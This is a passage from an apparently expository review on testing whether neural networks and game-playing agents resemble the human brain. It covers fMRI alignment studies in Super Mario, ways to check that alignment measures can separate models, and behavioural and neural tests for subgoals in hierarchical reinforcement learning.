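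Training can make a large difference, though. Botos and colleagues found that trained language models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as copies with random weights, in recordings from 21 people playing unfamiliar games. The input format may explain the contrast with Harel's result. An untrained convolutional network receives the screen as a picture and passes on a scrambled but fairly complete version of it. An untrained language model receives a written list of objects and coordinates, which it cannot combine into a layout without training.

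If a trained agent matches the data better than its untrained copy, the next step is to find out what kind of training matters. Cross and colleagues' DQN predicted brain activity better than a version trained on a different game, which suggests that learning about that game helped. Kemtur and colleagues ran a similar control across players. A network trained to imitate one person predicted that person's brain activity better than a network trained to imitate someone else.

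### Three training objectives in one network

*Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls in one design. Earlier studies disagreed about whether learning to act makes a network more brain-like. Cross's group found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning was more brain-like than a vision network. Paugam's group found the opposite in Super Mario Bros. when they compared an agent with ResNet, a large vision network trained on photographs. The models in these studies differed in architecture, training data and the layers compared, as well as in what they had learned to do.

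The 2026 experiment used about 15 hours of fMRI from each of five people playing 22 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers took one small network, with four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and trained it on three objectives:

- reinforcement learning, with rewards for moving right and scoring points, and penalties for losing time or lives;
- imitation, with a separate network for each player that predicted the buttons the player would press next;
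- a vision target, for which the network predicted what a deep layer of ResNet would produce from the same frame.

The researchers added an untrained copy and the original ResNet. The copies share one architecture, so they can compare the third layer of one with the third layer of another, and both layers have the same number of features. They fitted the regression on 80 per cent of the playthroughs of 20 levels, chose its penalty on another 10 per cent and tested it on the last 10 per cent.

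Reinforcement learning ranked first, followed by imitation, the vision target and the untrained network. This ranking was statistically significant for almost every layer and person, but the objectives differed by less than one percentage point of variance. An eLife reviewer, in the reports published with *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, wrote that the untrained network explained 6 or 7 per cent of the variance and that training added 1 to 2 points. With permuted input, the score fell below 0.1 per cent, so the untrained network's score reflects information about the screen. ResNet, with about a hundred times as many weights, did no better than the untrained network.

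Paugam and colleagues did not find the ordering they expected, in which early layers match visual areas and late layers match association and movement areas. The third convolutional layer of the trained networks scored best on average and in the individual regions they examined, but it led the other layers by less than half a point. For a given person and network, maps of the score across the brain had an average correlation of 0.995 between layers. The average was 0.97 between networks and 0.62 between people, so the maps depended far more on the person than on the network.

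The correlation of 0.995 is weaker evidence against an ordering than it looks. Visual cortex scores well and many other regions score badly whichever layer makes the prediction. These large differences dominate a correlation over the whole brain, so small shifts in the best layer from one region to the next would hardly change it. The comparison of layers within regions is better evidence against an ordering, but it covers only four layers. The researchers left out the first convolutional layer, which was very large and had predicted poorly in early trials, and the output layer, which differed between objectives.

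The maps also show why the regression should include button presses. Motor cortex was among the best-predicted regions for every network, including the untrained one, which has no policy. The regression contained only the network's activations, so it could not separate out the players' button presses.

The researchers also tested whether networks that play better predict brain activity better. Playing skill and brain prediction rose together during training, as any two quantities that improve with practice would. Once trained, however, the networks did not predict brain activity better on the levels they played well. The reinforcement-learning and imitation networks played well on few of the same levels, yet their brain scores across levels had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. How well a network predicted brain activity therefore depended mostly on the level.

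The eLife reviewers raised two points that limit what the small differences mean. One was that the networks may have been undertrained, because the paper gives no learning curves and does not compare the agent's game scores with those of the players. Another reviewer asked whether the networks had similar activations or whether the regression hid their differences, and suggested comparing them directly with RSA or a related measure. Oota and colleagues found a difference between models that raw prediction accuracy did not reveal. In a general vision-language model, the action and reasoning prompts explained similar amounts of unique variance (12.4 and 9.5 per cent), whereas in UI-TARS only the action prompt added anything. Putting the trained and untrained Mario networks into one regression would show whether they explain the same variance.

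### New game levels

Playthroughs of the same level share backgrounds, enemies and obstacles, even when they come from different days. A regression can therefore pass every test on new playthroughs by learning how the brain responds to particular scenery. To check for this, Paugam and colleagues left out two of the 22 levels when they trained the networks and fitted the regression.

Every network's scores fell steeply on the two new levels. The network trained on the vision target often did worse than predicting each region's average signal. The reinforcement-learning network held up best, followed by the untrained network and then the imitation networks. Harel and colleagues, using the same group's recordings, found the same steep drop on levels 5-1 and 6-3 for the trained agent, the untrained network and the game's memory. For most participants, moving to new levels lowered scores by more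 than any difference between the models.

Paugam and colleagues suggest that the game's graphics explain the untrained network's high score on familiar levels. Super Mario Bros. draws everything from a small set of images, so a particular combination of pixels can signal an abstract event such as a jump, and random filters detect such combinations well. A regression that relies on these combinations would fail when the scenery changes. The researchers conclude that small networks trained from scratch are not reliable enough for inferences about the brain, and that the field will probably need larger pretrained models. One reviewer pointed out that ResNet, which is large and pretrained, did not beat the untrained network in the study's own data.

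The eLife editors judged the evidence on familiar levels solid and the evidence for brittleness incomplete. A reviewer found the untrained network's collapse on the two new levels puzzling, because it had never been trained on any level, and suspected that the two levels were unusual or that the analysis had a fault. The reviewer ruled out the regression as the cause because it was not fitted to either set of test data. But this overlooks that the regression had been fitted to other playthroughs of the levels in the ordinary test set, and to no playthroughs of the two new levels. The regression could therefore fail on the new levels even though the network's weights never changed, and Paugam and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to this.

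Only two new levels were tested, so the reviewer's suspicion that they were unusual is hard to dismiss. Scores varied between levels even within the fit, so these two could just be hard to predict. Researchers could check this by fitting a regression to some playthroughs of the two levels and testing it on the rest. Scores would return to normal if the collapse reflected a failure to transfer, but stay low if the levels themselves were the problem. Leaving out each of the 22 levels in turn would also show how much the drop in scores varies.

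Another difficulty is that the players had practised all 22 levels, including the two that were new to the networks. They kept learning while the networks' weights stayed fixed, so a drop in the score could be partly due to changes in the players. Scans from late in the practice phase, when the players knew every level, would reduce this problem.

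## Checking that the measure can tell a right model from a wrong one

Three of the small Mario networks had learned different things and a fourth had learned nothing, yet their scores on familiar levels differed by only a point or two of variance. The networks may be about equally similar to the brain, or almost any network given the same screens might have scored about the same. To find out which, researchers have to test the measure on cases where they already know the answer.

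### Many models, similar scores

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 vision models with fMRI recordings from higher visual areas, choosing the models so that they could vary one property at a time. The images a model had trained on made the largest and most consistent difference to its score. Many models scored about equally high although their internal representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible. The group's earlier paper, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), had shown signs of this across 72 networks and 16 visual regions. In that study, even leaving out convolution entirely had very little effect on how well a network fitted the brain data.

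Architecture seems to affect the score less than training images do, which makes it harder to claim that an agent resembles the brain because of its hierarchical design.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers an explanation for the ties. Chen and Bonner analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions along which activity varies, in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that most networks had learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If the same holds for game-playing agents, the dimensions that distinguish a hierarchical agent probably barely affect its score. However, the study used natural images, and an agent trained on only one game may share fewer dimensions with other networks.

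*Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (Wang and Ponce, 2025) discusses evidence that a convolutional network's structure helps explain its match with the brain even before training. This and the earlier finding could both be true if training on the same kind of images makes networks with different structures more alike.

### Recording from a network instead of a brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used a network of known design in place of the brain. They recorded its activity, fitted candidate models to it by the usual methods, and checked whether the candidate with the right architecture scored highest.

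There was a practical reason to doubt that the measure could tell a right model from a wrong one. Against real recordings from macaques, the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.023 in V2, V4 and IT. Only the V1 scores clearly separated the models, and networks designed to imitate V1 scored highest there.

The test used six architectures: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines information across image patches without convolution or attention. The target was usually a second copy of one candidate, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Han and colleagues showed both networks 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects and recorded 3,000 units from each target layer. These conditions were much better than in a real experiment,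 where recordings are noisy and usually cover a few hundred neurons.

With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S could score highest when the target was ResNet18, and a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. CKA, a measure related to RSA, always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin.

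To measure the margin, they used an identifiability index,

(s_right − s_wrong) / (s_right + s_wrong),

where s_right is the score of the matching architecture and s_wrong is the average score of the others. If the right model scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. It was higher for deeper layers, and higher for realistic pictures than for textures and noise. The texture set contained only 135 images, against 3,000 or more in the other sets, so part of that difference may come from the amount of data. The effect of depth matters for tests of ordering, because such tests depend on identifying early layers as well as late ones.

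Han and colleagues then ran a harder and more realistic test, since an agent is expected to share only some broad design principle with the brain, not its exact architecture. They removed the target's own architecture from the candidates and asked whether 12 convolutional networks would, as a group, score higher than 14 transformers when the target was convolutional, and lower when it was a transformer. Across three targets, the two groups did not differ significantly in 15 layers under CKA and in 10 under regression. The scores of individual networks from the two groups overlapped in almost all layers, so the result could depend on which networks of each type a researcher picked.

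A claim about hierarchy is a broad claim of this kind. Han and colleagues distrust such inferences and cite the study by Nonaka's group as an example, because it took the better scores of single-path networks as a sign that feedforward connections matter in the brain. They also point out that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A score that high leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

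They conclude that the measures identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions, but that real conditions are far from ideal. For broad design principles, their data seem to fit the second, more pessimistic conclusion better. They suggest using stimuli designed to distinguish two particular architectures. For example, a network in which every unit receives input from the whole image should show interactions between distant parts of a picture that a network with only local connections lacks.

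Comparing two artificial networks can also test whether a method recovers the order of layers. Shah and Khosla matched pairs of language models from the Llama and Qwen families, where early layers presumably correspond to early layers. Matching all the layers jointly recovered that order, but matching each layer separately with optimal transport, regression or RSA did not. A study that picks the best layer for each area separately may therefore miss an ordering that exists. The order had little effect on prediction. Across six pairs of models, the joint matches scored between 0.38 and 0.56, and randomly reassigning the layers lowered the scores by only 0.009 to 0.048.

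*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish whose circuit is known. An automated search guided by a language model found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on held-out test data, but these models failed on new kinds of stimuli because they had learned statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure, the search recovered the mechanism. The failure resembles the collapse of the Mario scores on new levels, except that here the researchers could check each model against the true circuit.

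A similar test for an agent's hierarchy needs no scanner:

1. Train two copies of the hierarchical agent and two copies of its flat rival on the same game, each from different random starting weights.
2. Treat the first copy of the hierarchical agent as the brain. Record its activity during play, average it over groups of units to imitate voxels, smooth it over several seconds and add as much noise as the real scans contain.
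3. Run the planned analysis with the second copies as candidates.
4. Repeat with the first copy of the flat rival as the brain.

The analysis is usable only if it identifies the hierarchical agent in step 3 and the flat one in step 4. If it finds an ordering in both, an ordering in real scans is no evidence of hierarchy. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model would be convenient for testing timescale, because its designers fixed which part updates slowly.

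### Using other brains as the standard

No one can look up the right answer for a real brain, but other brains of the same species provide a reference. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model of an organism should behave like it and also resemble its brain as closely as one brain resembles another. The second condition needs two sets of distances under some chosen measure M:

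D_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different individuals i and j}
D_model = {M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every individual i}

Here Xᵢ is the recording from individual i and X_m is the model's activity for the same stimuli. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

When there are few data, a model can easily pass because the test finds no significant difference. Ten people give 45 pairs, but each person appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent and the effective sample is smaller than 45. Feather and colleagues accept that a model can pass because the recordings are poor, but they regard this as a fault of the dataset and recommend collecting more neurons, stimuli and repeats until the agreement between animals stops rising. In their view, once a model passes on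 good data, the benchmark has served its purpose and researchers need a harder one.

By this standard, the best models already reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individuals in standard datasets from macaque IT, human visual fMRI and mouse visual cortex. They fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, and gaps remain for hearing and language. An agent's supposed levels of control or planning should matter most in frontal areas, so the test may still separate good models from bad ones there. However, players of a game see different screens and may follow different strategies. For complex tasks, Feather and colleagues suggest measures that pick out what individuals have in common.

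Feather and colleagues also use the standard to answer Malhotra and Bowers's objection that predictive models predict IT largely from the background of a picture. They reply that IT itself carries information about backgrounds, so a model is not less brain-like for doing the same.

Another worry is that any score stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Feather and colleagues answer that their test does not depend on one measure and that researchers should use several. But someone could then report only the measure on which a favoured model passes, so researchers should specify their measures in the plan they write before the analysis.

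*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* uses animals to make that choice. Among the mappings that convert one individual's responses into another's most accurately, Thobani and colleagues want the strictest. To score how well a mapping matches one area across individuals and keeps different areas apart, they use

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, which gives 0.5. A mapping that is too strict might push a up to 0.8 and b to 0.9, for a score of 0.11, and one that is too flexible might bring them down to 0.2 and 0.25, for a score of 0.2.

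They first tried this on copies of one network trained from different random starts. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because each unit applies a non-linear function to its summed input. Before that step, the copies were close to linearly related. A mapping that undid the function, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the function was better at both predicting responses and telling layers apart. The stricter method of pairing individual units did worse on both counts. A more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network, predicted about as well but was worse at telling layers apart.

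In recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, the methods ranked in much the same order. In human fMRI, ordinary ridge regression was the most accurate at predicting activity in one person's visual areas from another's, and it separated the areas best. Its dissimilarities also followed the areas' distance in the visual hierarchy better than those from stricter methods. These results give some reason to use ridge regression on scans of people playing games, though the evidence comes only from visual areas and photographs.

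Thobani and colleagues also insist on mapping in both directions, since two brains can predict each other. In the human data, regression from model to brain hardly distinguished a network with a brain-like spatial layout from networks without one. Regression from brain to model separated them clearly and favoured the network with that layout. Only regression from brain to model reveals model activity that has no counterpart in the brain, which in an agent could be an entire layer. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge, however, that recording only some of an area's neurons may affect how well the brain predicts the model.

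### Comparing one area's relations to all the others

Both approaches can still leave several models tied. Höfling and colleagues add a test based on how areas relate to one another. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and distant areas worse. This profile is the area's alignment pattern. For a layer l of a model m and a set of N areas, it is the list

α = [M(l, area 1), M(l, area 2), …, M(l, area N)],

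where M is the alignment score. Höfling and colleagues compare the layer's list with the list for a real brain area by a Pearson correlation.

Here is a small invented example with four areas. The scores are fractions of the agreement between two people in each area.

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
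| Layer A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Layer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Layers A and B predict V1 equally well. Layer A predicts later areas less accurately, as a real V1 does. Layer B predicts every area about equally well, so it may contain a rich mixture of features that regression can fit to almost any data.

Höfling and colleagues applied this test to the 47 models whose scores had been hard to separate, using the same scans of people watching about 1,000 clips. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn from unlabelled video, had scored highest overall. CLIP and VGGT, which learns to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several views, had also scored among the best.

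Under regression, the best model matched or exceeded the agreement between two people in 13 of 19 visual regions. In LO1, a region on the side of the visual cortex, one version of CLIP reached 1.33 times that agreement. Under RSA, no model exceeded 0.86 times that agreement in any region, and the best score in V1 was 0.57.

The patterns were stable across people. Under RSA, one person's pattern correlated with the average of the others' patterns at 0.91 for V1 and at least 0.68 in every region. Höfling and colleagues also compared the patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections in 1,065 other people. The correlation was 0.82 for V1 but only 0.06 for V4, and it was above chance in six of the 19 regions, so wiring explains the patterns only in part.

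Every model fell short of the brain-to-brain level, and the highest-scoring models often didn't have the most brain-like patterns. The V-JEPA family did poorly in most regions. Under regression, these models predicted V1 and much later areas about equally well, like layer B in the example. When Höfling and colleagues required models to match the best on both score and pattern, only a few candidates remained in most regions.

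This tests a hierarchy claim more strictly than finding the best layer for each area does. An agent's early layer would have to predict V1 well and later areas less well, in roughly the same proportions as a person's V1 does. A network in which every layer predicts every area well would fail, even if its best layers fell in the right order.

However, the correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so it can be high even when the differences between them are smaller than the noise. In the earlier example of four layers whose scores differed by less than the noise, layer 1 scored 0.103, 0.101, 0.100 and 0.100 across the same four areas. Its correlation with the V1 pattern in the table above would be 0.90. Researchers therefore need to report the scores and the uncertainty of each pattern alongside the correlation. The method also needs recordings from many areas with a shared stimulus,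 and the evidence so far comes from people watching clips and includes no frontal areas.

### Keeping good predictors as tools

Despite these results, a model that ties with ten others is still a good tool if the aim is only to predict neural responses. Han and colleagues accept that rankings by prediction are valuable for practical applications.

Feather and colleagues list some of those applications. Researchers can try interventions on a model before trying them on a brain, and can use the model to design images that drive particular neurons strongly. Accurate prediction also helps with brain-computer interfaces, which translate neural activity into commands, although there a match to one patient may matter more than a match to people in general. A network is also easier to study than a brain because researchers can inspect every computation in it, and they can then test any explanation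 they find there as a hypothesis about the brain.

A tool needs checking under the conditions where it will be used. The Mario networks predicted brain activity on familiar levels but failed on two new ones. They might therefore help researchers choose moments from known levels for a follow-up scan, but not design a new level to activate a particular brain area.

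## Testing for subgoals and levels of planning in behaviour

Even a well-checked alignment score does not show whether a person or agent is working towards a subgoal, or intermediate target. A player who plans to clear the outer columns of aliens first and a player who shoots whatever is closest may see similar screens and press many of the same keys. Experimenters can tell these players apart by changing the game halfway through, timing responses, or offering a choice that matters only to someone with a subgoal. Brain recordings help when a theory predicts a signal at a particular moment. Many of these predictions come from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose stretches of behaviour as well as single actions.

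### Options and prediction errors at two levels

*Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) describes a version built on options. An option has a start condition (the situations in which the agent may choose it), its own policy, and an end condition. For example, "Go to the north door" might start anywhere in a room, pick steps that lead towards the door, and end at the door. The agent makes the single decision to take the option, and the option's policy then chooses the steps.

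Options shorten the search for a solution. With eight possible moves at every step, a seven-move route is one of about 2.1 million sequences. If the agent also has two options that together cover the route, it has ten choices at each step, and the route is one of 100 pairs of choices.

Like a DQN, the agent learns from the gap between what it expected and what happened. After a single action, this reward prediction error is

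δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the future reward the agent expects from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means that things went better than expected, and it strengthens the action. When the agent has chosen an option, it also computes an error for that choice. If the option ends after k steps, the error is

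δ(option) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s_end) − V(s_start).

Suppose an option takes three steps, gives no reward along the way, and leads from a situation valued at 0.60 to one valued at 0.90. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0.729 × 0.90 − 0.60, or about +0.06, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose that option in the first situation.

Inside the option, each step produces an error of its own:

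δ(step) = r + p + γVₒ(s′) − Vₒ(s).

Here Vₒ is the reward expected while option o is in control, and p is a pseudo-reward, an extra signal that arrives only when the agent reaches the option's subgoal. The upper level does not use p. Adding cream to coffee, for example, brings no reward until the first sip, but the agent can still learn from the pseudo-reward to add it efficiently.

A flat learner computes prediction errors only for the overall reward. If a learner shows a prediction error when its distance to a subgoal changes but its expected overall reward does not, it must be tracking the subgoal separately.

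### A parcel that jumps

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) built a game around this difference. Players used a joystick to drive a truck to a parcel and then to a house. The truck turned to face a random direction after every move, so each step took some thought. On some trials, the parcel jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

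The movements alone could not show whether people used subgoals. For any hierarchical policy, a flat policy can produce the same actions, as long as the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues therefore looked for the subgoal error in the brain.

The task uses the fact that if the truck and the house are the two foci of an ellipse, the route from truck to parcel to house is equally long for every parcel position on the curve. The parcel can therefore jump along the ellipse, closer to the truck or further away, without changing the total distance.

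In one of their simulated trials, the truck is 474 pixels from the parcel and 899 pixels from the house by way of the parcel. One move covers 50 pixels, so the next move should reduce these distances to 424 and 849. Instead, the parcel jumps, and the distances become 724 and 849. The model values a target n moves away at 0.9ⁿ. For the house, the error is 0.9 × 0.9^16.98 − 0.9^17.98 = 0, because the total distance is exactly what the learner expected. For the parcel, it is 0.9 × 0.9^14.48 − 0.9^9.48, or about −0.17. The same calculation gives the errors for the other simulated jumps:

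| Where the parcel lands | Total distance | Distance to parcel | Goal error | Subgoal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter total route | 599 | 424 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Longer total route | 1,449 | 424 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Same total, parcel closer | 849 | 124 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Same total, parcel further away | 849 | 724 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Same total, parcel equally far | 849 | 424 | 0 | 0 |

A flat learner shows no error in any of the last three rows. The last row is also the control condition, because the parcel visibly moves but neither distance changes.

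Nine people played, making 190 deliveries each on average, while the researchers recorded their EEG. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a jump, the voltage at the top of the head was more negative when the parcel had moved further away than when its distance had stayed the same (p < 0.01, one-tailed). Bad news about rewards produces a similar dip, although this one peaked later than usual.

An fMRI experiment with 30 other people varied the size of the jumps. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, rose with the predicted size of the subgoal error. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for how far the parcel had moved on the screen. Another 14 people saw the parcel jump closer. Activity in their right nucleus accumbens, a small reward-related structure, rose with the size of this positive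 error, but the effect in the left one was not significant.

A flat learner could still produce these signals if it found reaching the parcel rewarding in itself. To check, the researchers had 22 people choose between two parcels that differed in distance from the truck and in total route length. Someone who valued the pickup itself should have preferred the nearer parcel. Total distance strongly affected the choices (regression coefficient −7.6), but distance to the parcel had almost no effect (−0.16, p = 0.43). This rules out the simplest flat explanation, though the brain recordings came from different people.

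Jumps also attract attention, which is another possible explanation. When the researchers compared all jumps with trials on which the parcel stayed put, they found a voltage change in the opposite, positive direction. In the fMRI data, jumps activated regions linked to shifts of attention more than trials without jumps did, but activity in those regions did not follow the subgoal error.

A follow-up by Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, complicated the interpretation. When 30 people saw the parcel jump closer, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, became more active, as it had when the parcel jumped further away. The nucleus accumbens showed no effect, although this group was twice the size of the earlier one.

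A signal that rises for both good and bad surprises cannot indicate whether to strengthen or weaken an action. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that it may mark events worth learning from. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people keep track of a subgoal than that they use the specific learning rule with options. Players in both studies already knew how to play, so neither study tested whether the signal changes later behaviour.

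In a second follow-up experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both distances by amounts that were only weakly related. The medial prefrontal cortex responded to errors about the total distance but showed no response to subgoal errors. The correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of error may have hidden a weak effect, or people may have attended only to the level that mattered more. The follow-up also cites a 2013 experiment by Diuk and colleagues, in which separate stimuli presented errors at two levels and the striatum responded to both at once. To find a subgoal signal, an experimenter should therefore keep the overall prospects constant or present the two levels separately.

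### Where people divide a task

In the parcel game the subgoal is obvious. In most tasks people have to work out where to divide the problem, and a bad division makes learning harder. Botvinick and colleagues simulated an agent crossing four connected rooms to reach a goal. The agent learned faster with options that led to the doors than with single moves alone, and more slowly with options that led to spots beside the windows.

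Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, worked out which hierarchy is best for a given set of tasks. Their method multiplies together the number of alternatives at every decision, and the best hierarchy has the smallest product. A decision inside an option counts only once, because every task that needs the option can reuse it.

Suppose ten errands in a town share a four-step stretch, with three neighbouring places to choose from at each step. Without options, the stretch requires 40 separate decisions, so there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible combinations of choices. With an option for the stretch, each errand needs one choice among four alternatives (three neighbours and the option), and the four steps inside the option are chosen only once. That leaves 4¹⁰ × 3⁴, or about 85 million, combinations. But the option also adds an alternative to every other decision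 made where it can start, so useless options slow an agent down. Solway and colleagues prove that the best hierarchy by this count also minimises the average number of attempts needed to find a solution by trial and error.

The researchers then tested whether people divide tasks in this way. Forty people learned a town of ten places by practising which places were next to each other, without seeing a map. Every place had three neighbours, so none stood out, but two places formed the only link between the halves of the town. They then asked each person to place a bus stop that would be reachable from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, people chose the two linking places first 4.4 times as often as the others.

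Two more experiments left out the bus stop, because mentioning it might have prompted people to think about good locations. Ten people learned a town with a single bottleneck and then named, in any order, the places on a shortest route. They tended to name the bottleneck first, even though it was not the first place on the route. Another 21 people judged whether a given place lay on the shortest route between two others, and answered faster when it was the bottleneck. How often they had been asked about each place did not explain the difference.

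The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy divides it into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. The researchers chose a problem with two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. A flat planner that counted only moves would have no reason to favour either solution. Of 35 people, 17 mostly took the single-boundary solution, seven mostly took the other, and the rest showed no preference.

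Later studies tried to explain why people prefer these places. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a subgoal is good if it reduces the planning needed. Planning six steps ahead with three choices at each step means considering 3⁶ = 729 sequences. Planning three steps to a subgoal and then three beyond it means considering 27 + 27 = 54.

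Correa's group asked people for subgoals in 30 networks of eight places. According to the summary in *Learning to Decompose* (Li and McClelland, 2025), betweenness centrality fitted people's choices best of the accounts compared. It counts how many shortest routes between other places pass through a given place. On a street with five houses in a row, the middle house lies on four such routes, its neighbours on three each, and the end houses on none. The choices were also consistent with the idea that people save planning effort.

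*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people group the places on a mental map into clusters and plan between clusters before they plan individual steps. Li and McClelland report that people in this work grouped places that were close together, but also places that often occurred together or had similar rewards, so layout is not the only influence. People also preferred some subgoals to others in networks where every place was equally central, which betweenness cannot explain. Tomov and colleagues note that a learner with options but no model of where its actions lead could not show the behaviour their theory predicts, because it cannot plan. Evidence that someone uses subgoals therefore does not show that they learn from the option errors described above.

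People also divide rules into layers. In *Motor Demands Constrain Cognitive Rule Structures*, 22 people learned by trial and error which of four keys to press for each of four coloured shapes. They could memorise four separate links between pictures and keys, or treat colour as a context that selects a rule and shape as the input to that rule. In earlier experiments with this task, people tended to learn the layered version.

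When a new colour follows an old rule, only someone using layered rules should be able to identify the rule from one shape and then answer correctly for the other. Layered rules also predict slower responses when the colour changes than when only the shape does.

### Giving the same tests to an agent

Li and McClelland gave small neural networks the shortest-route problems from Correa's 30 networks and 50 larger ones. One transformer wrote out a route one place at a time, while another filled in the blanks of a route in any order. They trained both on three-quarters of the start-goal pairs and tested them on the rest. On the longer problems, the first transformer got the whole route right about 80 per cent of the time and the second about 98 per cent.

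When several routes were equally short, both networks tended to choose the one through the most central places, as a person with good subgoals would, even though training had shown them each correct route equally often. The preference also appeared in recurrent networks and in transformers that solved problems in towns they had not seen before, but not in networks trained on random walks. The effect was small and, in most cases, strongest early in training.

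None of these networks has a separate part that sets subgoals. Central places lie on more of the shortest routes by definition, so a network that learns short routes also learns to favour central places. A preference for a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that an agent plans in levels, even when people have the same preference.

The order in which an agent chooses the parts of a route is a better test. People named the bottleneck first. The network that could fill in blanks in any order tended to fill in central locations midway through the process, and its first choices did not match human subgoals. It still predicted with more certainty that the central places would appear somewhere on the route, so it had learned which places matter even though it did not start its plan with them.

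The parcel game would test an agent more directly than a person, because researchers can read an agent's value estimates instead of inferring errors from a brain scan. They would let a trained agent play, move the parcel along the ellipse, and compare the agent's value estimates just before and after the jump. If the agent has a single value estimate, a jump that keeps the total distance the same should not change it. An agent with a subgoal should have a second quantity that falls when the parcel moves away and rises when it comes closer.

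Three controls would make the test fair:

- Value estimates in a trained network are never exact, so the change should be larger than after jumps that leave both distances unchanged.
- Any agent that can steer to the parcel needs some information about where it is, so the quantity should also affect how the agent learns or acts.
- Developers often add a small bonus for picking up an object. An agent trained with one may show a "subgoal" error because the pickup is part of its ordinary reward. The choice between two parcels would reveal this, since such an agent should accept a longer total route to reach a nearer parcel.

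Many networks take the same time for every decision, so researchers need a substitute for response times. They can count the words a language model writes before it acts, or the cycles a recurrent network needs before its output stops changing. An agent that plans in levels should need more computation to choose a subgoal than to carry out the steps. But a flat agent may also slow down at a doorway, where there are more good moves to choose from. Researchers should therefore compare equally difficult decisions in the middle of a subgoal and at its end.

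An agent's errors can reveal more about how it plans than its successes. In another version of the four-room simulation, Botvinick and colleagues opened a shortcut between two rooms. An agent with only single moves learned to use it in 75 per cent of training runs. An agent that also had options leading to the doors still never took the shortcut at the end of training, and needed 11.8 moves on average instead of 9.7. A flat agent with rigid habits from earlier training could also miss the shortcut, so for a fair comparison both agents need the same experience before it opens.

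A flat agent with a good memory is the hardest alternative to rule out. Botvinick and colleagues describe an earlier recurrent network by Botvinick and Plaut that carried out everyday routines without separate units for tasks and subtasks. The network was still sensitive to the routines' hierarchical structure and transferred what it had learned to new problems. It could also adapt a subtask to its purpose, as people do when they pick up a pencil differently to write and to erase. Strict options handle such cases poorly, so an agent that performs each subtask identically in every context would be more hierarchical than a person.

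An agent's reliance on memory may be easier to detect in situations it has not stored, such as a new town, a new colour that follows an old rule, or a blocked route to a familiar subgoal. Each requires the agent to reuse one part of its behaviour. Even then, a large network may have learned so many similar situations that it generalises without a subgoal. The flat agent used for comparison should therefore also have the same memory capacity, and the test should come after both agents perform equally well on familiar problems.

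An agent that does not behave like a person is not necessarily flat, either. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (Ramadan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-stage decision task that people worked through one level at a time, sometimes going back to consider what would have followed from a different choice. The paper attributes this behaviour to three limits: people cannot process everything in parallel, can reconsider only so many alternatives, and have noisy memories. Recurrent networks trained with different combinations of these limits behaved like people only when they had all three.

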